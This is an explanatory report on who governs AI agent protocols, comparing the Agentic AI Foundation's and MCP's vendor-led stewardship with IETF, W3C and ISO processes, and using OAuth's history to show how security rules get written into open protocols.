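The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) has four membership tiers. Platinum costs $350,000 a year for a company that already belongs to the Linux Foundation, but the AAIF lists it as "Not Available" because the charter allows only eight platinum members. Anthropic, AWS, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have held those places since the launch. Each appoints one person to the Governing Board and one to the Technical Committee.

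Gold members pay $200,000 and together elect one person to the board. Silver members, who pay $5,000 to $75,000 depending on their size, have no seat. Neither do associates, which are universities, non-profits and public bodies that join for free. The foundation had 305 members by October 2026, and eight of them hold eight of the nine board seats. The US standards agency NIST and Firefox developer Mozilla joined that autumn as associates without a vote.

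The Agentic AI Foundation's board handles strategy and the budget, and its Technical Committee reviews projects that want to join, according to Techzine's *Google transfers A2A to the Agentic AI Foundation*. David Nalley of AWS chairs the board. An Anthropic employee chairs the committee, with a co-chair from Microsoft. By the end of October the foundation had ten projects, according to its *Projects* page. The newer ones include a gateway for agent traffic and a sandbox for running agents' code.

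The foundation also has working groups on "identity and trust" and on "security and privacy", which send proposals to the board and the committee. MCP's rules don't require its maintainers to adopt these proposals. The board could do more for security through its budget, for instance by paying for an analysis like that of Lotfi and colleagues before every release.

For its first three years, until December 2028, the charter lets each platinum member that has contributed projects veto changes to the charter, new rules or policies, an increase in the number of platinum members, and the admission of further projects. Bucknall and colleagues list Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as holders of this veto, but not Google, whose protocol arrived later through the Linux Foundation.

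They compared these rules with those of two other funds under the Linux Foundation. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The PyTorch Foundation hosts PyTorch, a software library researchers use to build AI models.

| | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on platinum members | Eight | None | None |
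| Board seats for platinum members | One each | One each | One each |
| Board seats for gold members | One in total | One per five members, at most three | One per three members |
| Board seats for silver members | None | One per ten members, at most three | One per ten members, at most three |
| Other board seats | None | Chairs of the technical committee and the users' board; two elected developers | One for associate members; one for the technical council |
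| Main technical body | One seat per platinum member | Eleven seats: the board elects six, user companies two, project maintainers one, and the committee itself two | One seat per platinum member, one per three gold members, and one for each qualifying project |
| Temporary veto for project donors | Three years | None | None |
| Control of the best-known project | MCP: two leads for life | Kubernetes: contributors elect seven people for two-year terms | PyTorch: a lead for life, whom a supermajority of core maintainers can remove |

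Eighteen companies joined the AAIF as gold members in December 2025, and seven more joined in the autumn of 2026. Those 25 would have eight seats under the PyTorch Foundation's formula, as many as the platinum members, and three under the CNCF's.

The CNCF also has an advisory board for companies that use its software without selling it. This may be the most useful idea in the table for security, because a bank that runs agents bears the losses from a weak rule, while much of the cost of a strict rule falls on companies that sell agents. A bank can join the AAIF as a gold member, as the Royal Bank of Canada did in October, but it shares its one seat with companies that sell agent software.

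### The accountability criticism

Bucknall and colleagues accept that many of these choices look harmless individually, but they are concerned about the combined effect. Every core maintainer of MCP works for one of the eight platinum companies. Three of the people who run MCP also sit on the AAIF's Technical Committee, and one of those three sits on the AAIF's board as well. Users and small developers cannot remove any of these people. At the IETF, by contrast, a randomly chosen group of participants fills the leading posts, and another such group can remove the people who hold them.

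The researchers say lead maintainers could use this power to favour their employer's models, block a feature that helps a competitor, or refuse a security measure their employer dislikes. They don't accuse anyone of abusing it.

The paper uses three kinds of legitimacy from political science to explain why this matters even if the maintainers behave well. Fritz Scharpf developed the first two in work on the European Union, and Vivien Schmidt added the third.

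- **Input legitimacy** depends on whether the people affected by a decision have a say in it. MCP gains some because anyone can contribute, and the AAIF loses some because of its platinum limit and its narrow board.
- **Throughput legitimacy** depends on how the decision-makers work, including whether they act openly and answer for their choices. MCP's maintainers hold their discussions largely in public, but nobody can hold the leads to account.
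- **Output legitimacy** depends on whether the results serve people well. A protocol that kept its users safe would have it even if two people wrote every word.

Bucknall and colleagues do not assess MCP's output. They concede that concentrated power might improve security, since a few determined people could impose a strict rule on everybody. That is a serious argument for the current arrangement, but the dispute over local servers counts against it. Four months after Anthropic gave MCP away, OX Security took its complaint to the company, which declined to change the default. An outsider who disagreed could have submitted a proposal, but a group led by two Anthropic employees would have decided whether to accept it.

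Anthropic may have had good technical reasons for its decision, and a more representative body might have made the same one. But developers have less reason to accept a controversial decision from a party with an interest in the outcome. Schmidt argues that a poor process can undermine trust in the results, and developers find it easier to ignore a security rule they distrust.

### The stewards' answer

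MCP's maintainers say that seats belong to individuals rather than companies, which should put the protocol ahead of corporate interests and prevent any one organisation from capturing it. A person also keeps their seat after changing jobs.

Giving MCP seats to individuals rather than companies also has a drawback. If a core maintainer from another company moved to Anthropic, Anthropic would gain a vote without any decision by the project. On A2A's committee, the member's former employer would appoint a replacement and the balance would stay the same. The personal rule would protect MCP better if the project also limited how many core maintainers one employer may have.

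MCP's rules contain some protection against conflicts of interest. Contributors who want to become members normally need sponsors from two different organisations. A core maintainer who settles a dispute inside a working group must not work for the same organisation as either side. Volunteers who moderate the project's chat must step aside from incidents that involve them. But lead maintainers can veto proposals, and the rules don't require them to step aside when a proposal would cost Anthropic money.

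The second argument is coherence. In the Model Context Protocol proposal that set out the ranks, the maintainers say they keep the core group small to preserve a "coherent technical vision while the project scales". Committees often settle disagreements by including everyone's favourite feature, and each addition gives attackers more to exploit. According to MCP's design principles, removing anything from the specification is "nearly impossible". A small group that often rejects additions may well produce a safer protocol than a large one that has to please its members.

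Keeping the protocol coherent is a good reason for a small group, but not for lifetime appointments. PyTorch also has a single lead who makes the final decisions, but its core maintainers can remove that person. MCP could adopt the same rule without enlarging the group or slowing ordinary decisions.

The third argument, speed, also supports only part of the arrangement. Fortnightly votes on the specification are useful when attackers find a new method. A five-day comment period on the governance rules doesn't help in an emergency, because no attack requires the project to change its succession procedure within a week. Bucknall and colleagues found only one arrangement with an end date, the three-year veto in the AAIF's charter, which weakens any argument the maintainers might make that tight control is temporary, for a period of fast growth.

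### Could dissenters leave?

Anyone unhappy with the maintainers can, in principle, fork MCP, which means copying it and developing it separately. The Apache 2.0 licence on MCP's specification and code permits this but gives no right to the project's name. In some open-source projects, leaders act with more restraint because they know contributors could leave for a fork.

Copying a protocol's text is easy, but a fork would also need hosts that support it and servers that implement it. The main hosts include Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, and their makers are all platinum members of the AAIF. Security researchers could publish a stricter version of MCP, but servers built for it would reach almost nobody unless one of those companies adopted that version. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that direct competition is probably infeasible, partly because the likely backers of a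 rival already support MCP.

IBM's experience with its own agent protocol suggests they are right. IBM released the Agent Communication Protocol in March 2025 and merged it into A2A five months later. That protocol was a separate design, not a fork, and IBM got a seat on A2A's committee, so the merger was hardly a defeat. But if a company of IBM's size preferred a committee seat to running a rival protocol, smaller groups have little chance of sustaining one. A fork also could not count on being accepted by the AAIF, because Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto new projects until the end of 2028.

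The threat to leave is more credible from Google or Microsoft, which could change their own hosts. That threat may well keep the lead maintainers from favouring Anthropic too openly. But it protects large companies from one another, and users can't make a comparable threat. Bucknall and colleagues note that the argument also depends on the assumption that only contributors have a legitimate interest in how the project works.

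Forking one of the official libraries is much easier than forking the protocol. A stricter library could refuse any launch command not on an approved list and still exchange the same messages with existing servers. But developers would have to hear about it and choose it.

### How vendor stewardship does on the five questions

The people who write the rules know the subject. Delimarsky, for example, co-wrote MCP's authorisation rules, led the November 2025 release of the specification and co-leads the security group. But he and all the other core maintainers work for companies that would have to implement any strict rule in their own products. A2A's committee members also know the subject, and their employers' stake in the rules is a weakness there too. Neither project reserves a vote for organisations that only use agents, or for independent security researchers.

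Checking has improved since 2026, because a proposal that changes MCP's visible behaviour now can't become final until it has a conformance test. The test must cover every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal, or its author must document any omission. The reference implementation has to pass, but commercial hosts and servers don't have to take the test. The test also doesn't have to cover recommendations for making implementations harder to attack, which include many of the measures that matter most for security, such as limiting a server's privileges.

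Violators face few penalties from either project. The maintainers can expel a person who breaks the code of conduct, but neither project's governance rules set a penalty for a host that skips the approval screen. The most promising way to enforce the rules is through MCP's trademark. Linux Foundation policies already govern its use, and the project could reserve a mark for products that pass its tests.

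Vendor stewardship is weakest on who can overrule or remove the decision-makers. LF Projects can block an amendment to MCP's governance but can't propose one, and it has no vote on individual security rules. A2A does somewhat better because each company can replace its own representative and a majority can outvote any one company. How A2A sets up its permanent committee will show whether the eight companies are willing to share votes with anyone else.

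MCP changes quickly by the standards of technical rule-making. The proposal to remove sessions dates from March 2026 and took effect in July. The one to remove the opening handshake took about thirteen months. Even the faster of these is far too slow a response to an attack like postmark-mcp. The maintainers handle urgent flaws through a separate channel, with private reports and immediate escalation to a core or lead maintainer. If the maintainers agree that the behaviour is a flaw, a fix can reach the official libraries without waiting for a new version of the protocol.

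## Could a standards body do it better?

Nobody at the IETF holds a post for life, and no company can appoint anyone to the group that approves IETF standards. The IETF already maintains protocols that carry MCP and A2A messages, such as HTTP and the encryption protocol TLS, as well as OAuth, which MCP uses to grant access. In July 2026, IETF participants met in Vienna to discuss a standard for communication between agents. Most who voted wanted the IETF to do this work, but most also rejected the proposed scope.

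### How the IETF makes a standard

The IETF has no members. Anyone can join a mailing list for free, argue about a draft or submit one, as Syed did with his guidance on MCP. Participants speak for themselves, not their employers. Most of the work happens in working groups, each with a charter that defines its task, and related groups form an area. IETF (2024) counted seven areas in its guidelines for working groups. The area directors and the IETF's chair make up the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves charters and standards.

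Take the loss of identity in delegation, where a customs agent can't tell which user is behind the carrier's agent that contacted it. An IETF standard on this would go through six stages:

1. Somebody publishes an Internet-Draft, a working document that lapses after six months unless its author renews it.
2. If no existing group covers the subject, supporters ask for a "Birds of a Feather" (BoF) session, which IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* describes as an initial discussion of a topic.
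3. The IESG approves a charter for a working group. Any IESG member can block the text until its supporters deal with an objection.
4. The group adopts a draft and revises it, by email and at meetings, until its chairs find that there is rough consensus.
5. The whole IETF has a last chance to comment, and a volunteer from a team of security reviewers usually reads the draft for weaknesses.
6. The IESG ballots on the draft. Any member, including the directors for security, can hold it up with a written objection that the authors have to resolve. The draft then becomes an RFC, the IETF's term for a published document.

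To judge whether there is rough consensus, the chairs ask whether the group has understood and answered each objection, even if the person who raised it is still unhappy. IETF guidance from 2014 describes how five people in favour could have rough consensus against a hundred opposed, because the hundred had no unanswered technical objection. This makes it harder for a company to win by sending more employees, but it leaves a lot to the chairs' judgement. Chairs sometimes gauge opinion by asking people to hum. BTW Media's *the humming test and the problem of reproducibility* accepts humming as a way to explore opinion but argues that outsiders should be able to reconstruct how the chairs reached the final decision.

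Every RFC must have a security considerations section. Under guidance from 2003, authors should explain which attacks the protocol prevents, which it doesn't, and which they left out of scope and why. MCP proposals also need a security statement. The main difference is that the IETF has people outside the working group check the text before publication, whereas MCP's core maintainers judge proposals for their own protocol.

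A nominating committee chooses the area directors and the chair. A public lottery picks the committee's ten voting members from volunteers with a record of participation, such as attending three of the last five meetings. No more than two voting members may have the same employer. The committee fills about half the IESG's seats each year, usually for two-year terms, and a separate board confirms its choices.

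Twenty eligible participants can petition to recall an office-holder. A second committee, also drawn by lot, then investigates and can remove the person by a three-quarters vote. Participants can also appeal a decision by a working group's chairs to the area director, then the IESG and finally the Internet Architecture Board. MCP has no equivalent recall or appeal process for its two lead maintainers.

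### Who actually turns up

Standards work takes years, so most regular participants have an employer who pays for their time. *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026), the request for the Vienna session, lists nine supporters. Three work for Huawei and two for Cisco, and others work for Alibaba, Nokia and China Mobile. None is listed as working for Anthropic or Google. Network equipment makers have commercial interests just as model makers do, and Cisco also has a seat on A2A's committee.

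A few people also write much of the text. By July 2026 the IETF listed twelve drafts related to the proposal, and eight had one of four surnames in their file names. This count overstates the concentration a little, because some are newer versions of earlier drafts. But anyone who wants to redirect such an effort has to persuade a small group of prolific authors or write a competing draft.

The third criticism concerns how participants treat one another. The anthropologist Corinne Cath, who spent years studying the IETF, describes a culture of abrasive argument that drives people away, women in particular. Since 2016 the IETF has had a formal procedure for harassment complaints, and chairs remind participants of it when they open a session, but it does little about meetings that are merely unpleasant. The people who leave may include those with the most useful evidence on agent security,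 such as researchers at small firms or staff at a hospital that runs agents and has no other reason to attend.

### The Vienna meeting

The IETF took a year to get from an early proposal on agents to a meeting that could recommend a working group. In July 2025, a session that sorts new ideas sent a proposal for "agent://" addresses to an exploratory birds-of-a-feather (BoF) meeting (IETF, 2025). That November, about 250 people, half of them online, joined an informal meeting in Montreal. One of its organisers argued in IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026) that standards from a body like the IETF usually spread further than a single vendor's work. In March 2026, another exploratory BoF reviewed agent projects inside and outside the IETF, according to the Internet Society. About 100 people also attended a side meeting on security, and *Minutes for IETF 125 AI Agent Security Side Meeting*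 lists the lack of fine-grained access control among the gaps they identified.

The Vienna session, on 23 July 2026, was about a proposed working group called agentproto, short for Agent Communication Protocols. The IETF's attendance list has 368 names. The group's supporters wanted to write documents on use cases and on gaps in existing protocols, a framework showing how the standards fit together, and a new session protocol.

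A session in this sense tracks everything that belongs to one job, across several agents and kinds of media. In the supporters' example, a user booking a business trip cancels the hotel but keeps the flight. The cancellation has to reach the right agents and stop the right work while everything else continues. The slides for the meeting, IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), argue that HTTP can't do this because it has no sessions. WebSocket, which keeps a connection open, can't give one message priority over another or shut down only part of an exchange.

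The chairs then asked for a show of hands on eight questions. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) gives the results:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
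| Is the proposed scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the proposed deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a working group form, with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you help to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The votes don't bind the IETF, which confirms consensus on its mailing lists. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the presenters, warned against reading the vote on scope too harshly, since people may have found it incomplete rather than wrong. Even so, attendees wanted the IETF to do something about agents but didn't agree on what.

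The last line of the table may be the most important, because a protocol's security rules protect nobody unless developers build the protocol into their products. More than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as offered to implement the result.

### The case for a new layer, and the case against

The supporters' main argument was fragmentation. MCP, A2A and other systems each manage context, the information for a task, in their own way, so an agent that uses several of them needs custom code to connect them. Suhas Nandakumar, speaking as an implementer, described dozens of agent frameworks with their own transports and no common message format. Cullen Jennings of Cisco wanted security well beyond current practice, and thought the IETF's rigour on security and privacy was a reason to do the work there. He conceded that some uses of agents may be impossible to secure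 reasonably today.

Several experienced participants doubted there was anything for a protocol to solve. Mark Nottingham asked why a protocol should manage context when the programs at each end could do it. Richard Barnes suggested that this was a problem for applications, and pointed out that established internet protocols, such as those for email and the web, have no way to pause and resume a task either. Stephen Farrell worried about authorisation. He said that the information agents would need to pass along is very complicated, and that nobody had shown they could handle it safely. He proposed waiting until others had a working example and then deciding which gaps the IETF should fill.

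Farrell's caution is sensible for the session protocol, since a standard for something nobody has built could easily be wrong. It is less convincing for the narrower problem of identity, and the IETF could start there, because Lotfi and colleagues have already described a specific flaw in A2A and checked a fix with software.

Santosh Pallagatti raised the most difficult question for the supporters when he asked why the developers of MCP and A2A would rebuild them on a new IETF layer when, he said, both already manage sessions and context at scale. The timing made the question harder to answer, because MCP's maintainers were about to remove sessions from their protocol that same month. A2A already has an identifier that agents working towards the same goal can share.

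The supporters gave two reasons for a separate protocol. Jonathan Rosenberg, one of the nine who requested the meeting, thought MCP's trouble with sessions showed the need for one, and believed it could offer sessions without making services harder to run on many machines. The other reason was live voice and video, because an assistant on the phone has to react at once when a caller interrupts. These advantages matter to a company that sells voice agents, but they give the developer of an email server little reason to change anything.

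Ted Hardie's answer was more promising. He suggested describing the work as carrying context across trust boundaries, such as from one company's agent to another's, so that developers of MCP and A2A would not see it as a replacement for their protocols. Brian Trammell added that the IETF could define what a context identifier means, for A2A to then adopt. Adopting a definition would take A2A's developers far less work than moving to a new layer, and it would let them track a job that passes through other companies' systems. Someone from MCP had also proposed a change to the draft charter, which suggests that MCP's maintainers were at least willing to talk.

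None of these plans would give the IETF control over MCP or A2A. The chairs told the meeting that a working group could refer to the two protocols and coordinate with them but could not direct them. The draft charter also excludes the security of agents' behaviour, although it does cover protocol-level user confirmation as a way to limit the damage. Covering confirmation could be valuable, because MCP only recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call. But an IETF rule on confirmation would bind MCP hosts only if their makers adopted the new standard.

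The responsible area director, Charles Eckel, promised a new mailing list and invited changes to the charter. By autumn, other IETF documents referred to agentproto as an established effort. The charter of a new group on finding agents, approved in October, names agentproto as an example of a working group to coordinate with, and the agenda of a November session in San Francisco lists it as related work. Neither document includes a charter for agentproto, and it is still unclear whether its supporters have resolved the objections to its scope.

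### Smaller jobs for the IETF

Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN) has a narrower task and has moved faster. It deals with how a program finds an agent and learns which protocols the agent supports, for instance by looking up a company's domain name. At the July meeting, participants mostly discussed scope, and one argued that the group should define trust before discovery. The area director expected the charter to be ready for the November meeting, according to the IETF's notes. The IESG approved it by 22 October.

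The August draft of the charter required the group only to "consider" confidentiality and integrity, meaning protection against eavesdropping and alteration. According to the IETF's ballot record, Roman Danyliw, a member of the IESG, blocked the text and asked whether the group could then ignore both. In the approved charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), the group's work "will provide integrity" for all discovery information, but the requirement to consider confidentiality is gone. Dropping it is easier to defend for information that is public anyway, although an eavesdropper might still learn who is looking for which agent.

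One reviewer with no stake in the group's success could insist on binding wording and get it before any technical work began. In MCP, an outsider who objects to a SHOULD can file a proposal but can't delay a release.

DAWN won't deal with false claims about skills. Its charter excludes catalogues of capabilities, the management of agents' identities and methods for judging trust.

Another working group, Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE), handles identity. In August, Eckel noted that WIMSE was adopting a draft on AI agent identity and authorisation. The draft relies on OAuth for delegation and, of the IETF's efforts, comes closest to addressing A2A's delegation problem.

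Supporters of a third proposal want a common data model for records of what agents do, according to the IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. Investigators could then follow an incident from an MCP call into an A2A task without translating between two companies' logs. Kuehlewind (2026) circulated a draft AUDIT charter in May, in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*.

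Common records would help only if they led to somebody responsible. At the Vienna meeting, Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that sessions end and credentials expire, so an investigator may find a valid identity in a log and still not learn who owned the agent. Common records would also reduce privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks how identifying agents affects the people they act for. A complete log of an email agent's activity would show whom its user writes to and when.

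The IETF held the AUDIT session in San Francisco in November. The agenda covered privacy, the difference between logging and auditing, and uses ranging from personal agents to company cloud systems. It is unclear whether the session produced enough support for a working group, and the IESG would still have to approve a charter.

### W3C, ISO and the ITU

In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) found less direct duplication between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) than one might expect. The W3C, which maintains many of the web's standards, has so far worked on agents mainly in community groups. Almost anyone can start one, and their reports are not W3C standards. Chang (2025) reports that a community group on agent protocols discussed in late 2025 how A2A agents could verify each other through a federation of trusted organisations. The Semantic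 Agent Communication Community Group's draft charter covers identity, delegation and logs. WebMCP, a proposal that lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the user's browser, also came out of a community group. The W3C has also approved an interest group on the web and AI, but interest groups discuss problems and don't write standards.

ISO has published a standard for how organisations manage AI systems and a common vocabulary for AI that defines "AI agent". The ITU, a United Nations agency, has a recommendation that covers requirements for agents built on large models and methods for evaluating them. These documents could help a company decide whether to buy an agent, but they don't specify the messages between an agent and a tool.

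National standards organisations vote at ISO and governments vote at the ITU, so both bodies can claim to represent countries, which the IETF cannot. They are much harder for an individual researcher to join than the IETF, because researchers normally have to go through a national organisation or an employer.

ISO can also adopt a finished specification from elsewhere. The Linux Foundation's SPDX, a format for listing the components of a program, became an ISO standard this way in 2021. The AAIF could try the same with MCP. ISO recognition might make MCP easier for governments and large companies to require in their contracts, but MCP's developers would still have written its rules, without the independent drafting that critics of the AAIF want.

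### What OSI's defeat does and doesn't prove

People who think formal bodies are too slow can point to Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete set of network protocols that ISO began to develop in 1977. ISO worked with the ITU's predecessor and published OSI's basic model in 1984. From August 1990, the US government required federal agencies to buy network products that supported OSI.

By then its rival, TCP/IP, was well established. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, had switched to it on 1 January 1983, and the University of California at Berkeley included it in its version of Unix that year. Programmers could read the TCP/IP documents for free and try working code, while OSI products arrived late and buyers had to pay for the standards. The US dropped its purchasing rule in 1995. Slow committees were one reason OSI lost, along with cost, complexity and the lack of working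 software.

This history is weak evidence against standards bodies in general, because the IETF developed the winning protocols further. It is better evidence against designing a large system before anybody uses it. The full agentproto plan looks more like OSI than TCP/IP here, because it would add a new layer when MCP already has thousands of servers, and few people have offered to implement the plan.

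The comparison with TCP/IP has other flaws. The US Defense Department paid for the early work on TCP/IP, and no company controlled both the protocol and the main programs that used it. The same few companies influence both MCP and the main programs that use it, so its wide use is weak evidence that developers would have chosen the same rules under neutral control.

More importantly for security, TCP/IP won without encryption or strong identity checks in its basic protocols, and engineers spent decades adding them. Speed helped TCP/IP spread, along with its weaknesses. Part of OSI survived too. The certificates that websites use to prove their identity follow X.509, a format from the ITU's predecessor that the IETF later adapted for the internet. This formal body's work on identity outlived the rest of OSI because others could use it separately.

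The dispute also shaped the IETF's procedures. In 1992 the board that oversaw the internet's design proposed basing the next version of the Internet Protocol on part of OSI. Participants rebelled, and the reforms that followed moved the choice of leaders from a self-selecting group to the nominating committee.

### What a handover would involve

The IETF could also take over an existing protocol, as it did with QUIC. Google began developing QUIC in 2012 to make web connections faster and tested it in its own browser and on its servers. An IETF working group formed in 2016 and published the standard in 2021. The group replaced Google's method for setting up encryption with TLS 1.3, which had been through a separate IETF review.

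QUIC avoids most of OSI's problems because the protocol already worked and its largest user wanted the standard. MCP also works and has large users, but its lead maintainers would have to agree to give up control, and the AAIF's leading companies would probably have to support the move to the IETF. The IETF would insist on authority to change the text, which is the main benefit for an outside critic and the main drawback for the current maintainers.

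Transferring all of MCP to the IETF would also be a poor fit for the parts that change every few months. It would be more practical to leave tool calls and descriptions with the current maintainers and have the IETF define how agents prove their identity, pass on authority and keep records. Both MCP and A2A need these functions, and neither project can impose its solution on the other.

### Would the IETF do better?

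The IETF has fairer procedures than MCP for deciding who writes the rules, but less of the relevant expertise. A security researcher can join a working group without an invitation, and no large company has a reserved vote. But the rules would fit the main hosts only if the developers of those hosts took part, and the list of agentproto's supporters suggests that many of them are still putting their effort into MCP and A2A.

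The IETF is also better at removing decision-makers. Even if nobody ever used the recall procedure, an area director who ignored the community would need a new nominating committee's support to serve another term. Critics can appeal decisions much sooner than that.

The IETF's strengths in checking are more mixed. Its review is good at finding flaws in a specification. While its participants were writing TLS 1.3, academic teams built mathematical models of the drafts and found an attack in time for the working group to prevent it. Lotfi and colleagues applied a related method to A2A only after version 1.0 was out. But the IETF doesn't certify products, and it generally doesn't require conformance tests. MCP now requires one for many new features, so moving it to the IETF could weaken checking unless the tests stayed in place.

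The IETF can't fine a company that ignores an RFC, remove its server from a registry or cut off its access to Claude or ChatGPT. The AAIF's member companies can refuse connections from software that breaks a rule, so the IETF would depend on them to enforce a requirement on identity.

The IETF would also move more slowly than MCP's maintainers. The August draft of DAWN's charter schedules the group's protocol for submission in December 2027, about fourteen months after the group formed, with final review to follow. MCP's maintainers removed sessions in about four months. Developers may use a method of identifying agents for twenty years, so a wait of more than a year for one is tolerable, but a host's maker that discovers a new kind of tool poisoning needs to change its product the same week.

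## What does OAuth show about writing security into an open protocol?

OAuth is the usual way to give a program access to a user's account with another company, and MCP has relied on it since March 2025. Three kinds of group have set its rules. A few engineers drafted the first version informally, the IETF wrote the second, and MCP's maintainers now choose which parts agents have to use.

### Access to a calendar without the password

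Before OAuth, a program that wanted to read someone's calendar usually asked for the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this: the program had to store the password, it could reach everything in the account, and the user could shut it out only by changing the password, which also shut out every other program that used it. Under OAuth, the program instead gets an access token, a string of characters that stands for limited permission.

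Suppose Ana wants the agent in her chatbot to read her calendar but not change it. The chatbot is the client. Ana logs in at an authorisation server, and another server holds the calendar. The calendar company may run both servers.

1. The chatbot registers with the authorisation server. It gives its name and a return address, where Ana's browser should go after she has decided, and receives a client ID.
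2. The chatbot generates a random secret and computes a fingerprint of it. It then opens the login page in Ana's browser and passes along its client ID, its return address, the fingerprint and the permission it wants, here to read events.
3. Ana logs in and sees a consent page with the chatbot's name and request. She agrees. The chatbot never sees her password.
4. The authorisation server sends her browser to the return address with a short-lived code that works once.
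5. The chatbot sends the code and the original secret directly to the authorisation server, which checks the secret against the fingerprint and returns an access token.
6. The chatbot attaches the token to each request. The calendar server lets it read events and refuses to delete them.

The secret and its fingerprint make up a method called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). A thief who intercepts the code in step 4 can't use it without the secret. PKCE dates from 2015, so the 2012 standard didn't include it. That standard also didn't define the registration in step 1, and registration later caused MCP the most trouble.

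### From a small group to the IETF

OAuth began in November 2006, when a few developers who wanted to connect their websites found no open standard for the access they needed. They and others published version 1.0 in October 2007. Clients signed their requests with a secret key, so an eavesdropper could not simply reuse an intercepted request.

In April 2009 developers disclosed a serious flaw in OAuth. An attacker could start a request for access, trick someone else into approving it, and then complete the request. The group fixed the flaw in version 1.0a. By then supporters had taken OAuth to the IETF, which published version 1.0 in April 2010 as an informational document, without the status of a standard. An IETF working group was already writing version 2.0.

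### The quarrel over version 2.0

*The OAuth 2.0 Protocol Framework* (Hammer-Lahav, Recordon and Hardt, 2010), a draft from December 2010, lists an editor from Yahoo! and co-authors from Facebook and Microsoft. The editor, by then known as Eran Hammer, resigned in July 2012, three months before the final version was published, and took his name off the document. He said that, compared with version 1.0, the result was "more complex, less interoperable, less useful, more incomplete" and, worst of all, less secure. He blamed a conflict between web developers, who wanted something simple, and suppliers to large companies, who wanted it to accommodate their customers' existing systems. He said the group often left disputed points for each developer to decide.

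One of his complaints was that version 2.0 no longer required signatures, so anyone who gets hold of its usual "bearer" token can use it. The other was that it had too many options. *OAuth is not a protocol* (2012) put this second complaint most clearly, noting that a web browser can talk to any web server without prior arrangement, but an OAuth client can't do the same with every OAuth server. The article suggested treating most of OAuth as a set of guidelines and writing a separate protocol for logging in.

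Dick Hardt, who took over as editor, conceded much of this in the published standard, warning that OAuth alone was "likely to produce a wide range of non-interoperable implementations". He expected later documents to define narrower versions, known as profiles, and to fill gaps such as client registration.

Tim Bray, then at Google, defended version 2.0 on his blog, ongoing (2012). He wrote that many people already used it to reach Google's services, and he thought interoperability was a matter of degree. In a second post, ongoing (2013), he agreed that OAuth was a framework and far too big, but said companies could build good protocols from the parts they needed. He argued that encrypted connections would protect bearer tokens from eavesdroppers, and said he had heard many complaints that version 1.0's signatures were hard to get right. Hannes Tschofenig, who co-chaired the working group,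 played down the editor's resignation in a message to an IETF mailing list (Tschofenig, 2012), writing that the editor had lost an argument over a security design, as happens in other groups.

James Roper, a reader of Bray's blog, gave him the best reply. He argued that Google could have made any design work, because so many developers wanted access to its services that somebody would write the missing software. A start-up needs a protocol that just works, and can't expect its developers to read ten pages of security advice first. Most MCP servers come from people in the start-up's position.

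Hammer was right that OAuth 2.0 would interoperate poorly, but wrong about its usefulness. Parecki (2015) found in *So you implemented an OAuth 2.0 API* that most implementations still did not interoperate, but that they were often similar enough for developers to manage. OAuth spread anyway, though it took longer to find out whether it was secure.

### Twelve years of repairs

The working group knew about most of the dangers early. Lodderstedt, McGloin and Hunt (2011) drafted *OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations* more than a year before the standard appeared. The IETF published the final version as RFC 6819 in January 2013. It describes possible attacks on OAuth and defences against them.

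*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700; Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers kept exploiting known weaknesses, most of which OAuth's threat model had already covered. Banks, health services and governments had also started to use OAuth, with more at stake than its designers had planned for. The document therefore turned much of the old advice into firm rules and withdrew several options.

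| Allowed in 2012 | Problem | Rule in 2025 | OAuth 2.1 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Implicit" flow: the browser receives the access token directly, without a code | Tokens leak, and a thief can use them | SHOULD NOT use, unless other measures prevent this | Removed |
| Password flow: the user types the password into the client | The client sees the password, and users learn to type it in the wrong places | MUST NOT use | Removed |
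| Partial matching of return addresses | An attacker may be able to redirect the code | Exact match, except for port numbers on the user's own machine | Exact match |
| Code flow without PKCE | A thief can use an intercepted code | Clients that can't keep a secret MUST use PKCE; others should | PKCE by default |

The implicit flow was included because it saved time for programs running inside a browser, and the password flow was meant for highly trusted programs with no alternative. Both came with warnings. Browsers later changed how they handle the part of a web address that carried the token, so the implicit flow lost some of the protection its designers had counted on. The password flow doesn't fit two-factor login.

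Some of OAuth's early weaknesses reflected practical difficulties at the time. The 2012 standard did not require encryption for return addresses because this would have been a significant hurdle for many client developers. Under the 2025 rules, servers must not send responses to those addresses over unencrypted connections.

Hammer's complaint about bearer tokens also looks stronger now than it did in 2012. The 2025 document recommends tying each token to the program that received it, and one of the proposals pending at MCP in March 2026 would do the same. But signatures would not have prevented the problems with return addresses, and version 1.0 already had signatures when developers found the 2009 flaw.

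OAuth 2.1 is supposed to collect the surviving rules in one document. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) had reached its sixteenth draft by September, and its section on browser-based programs still contained a note to fill in the text later. The working group plans to submit it for approval in December 2026. Bray had suggested in January 2013 that, after "a couple years' experience", somebody write down the useful subset of OAuth and give it a name.

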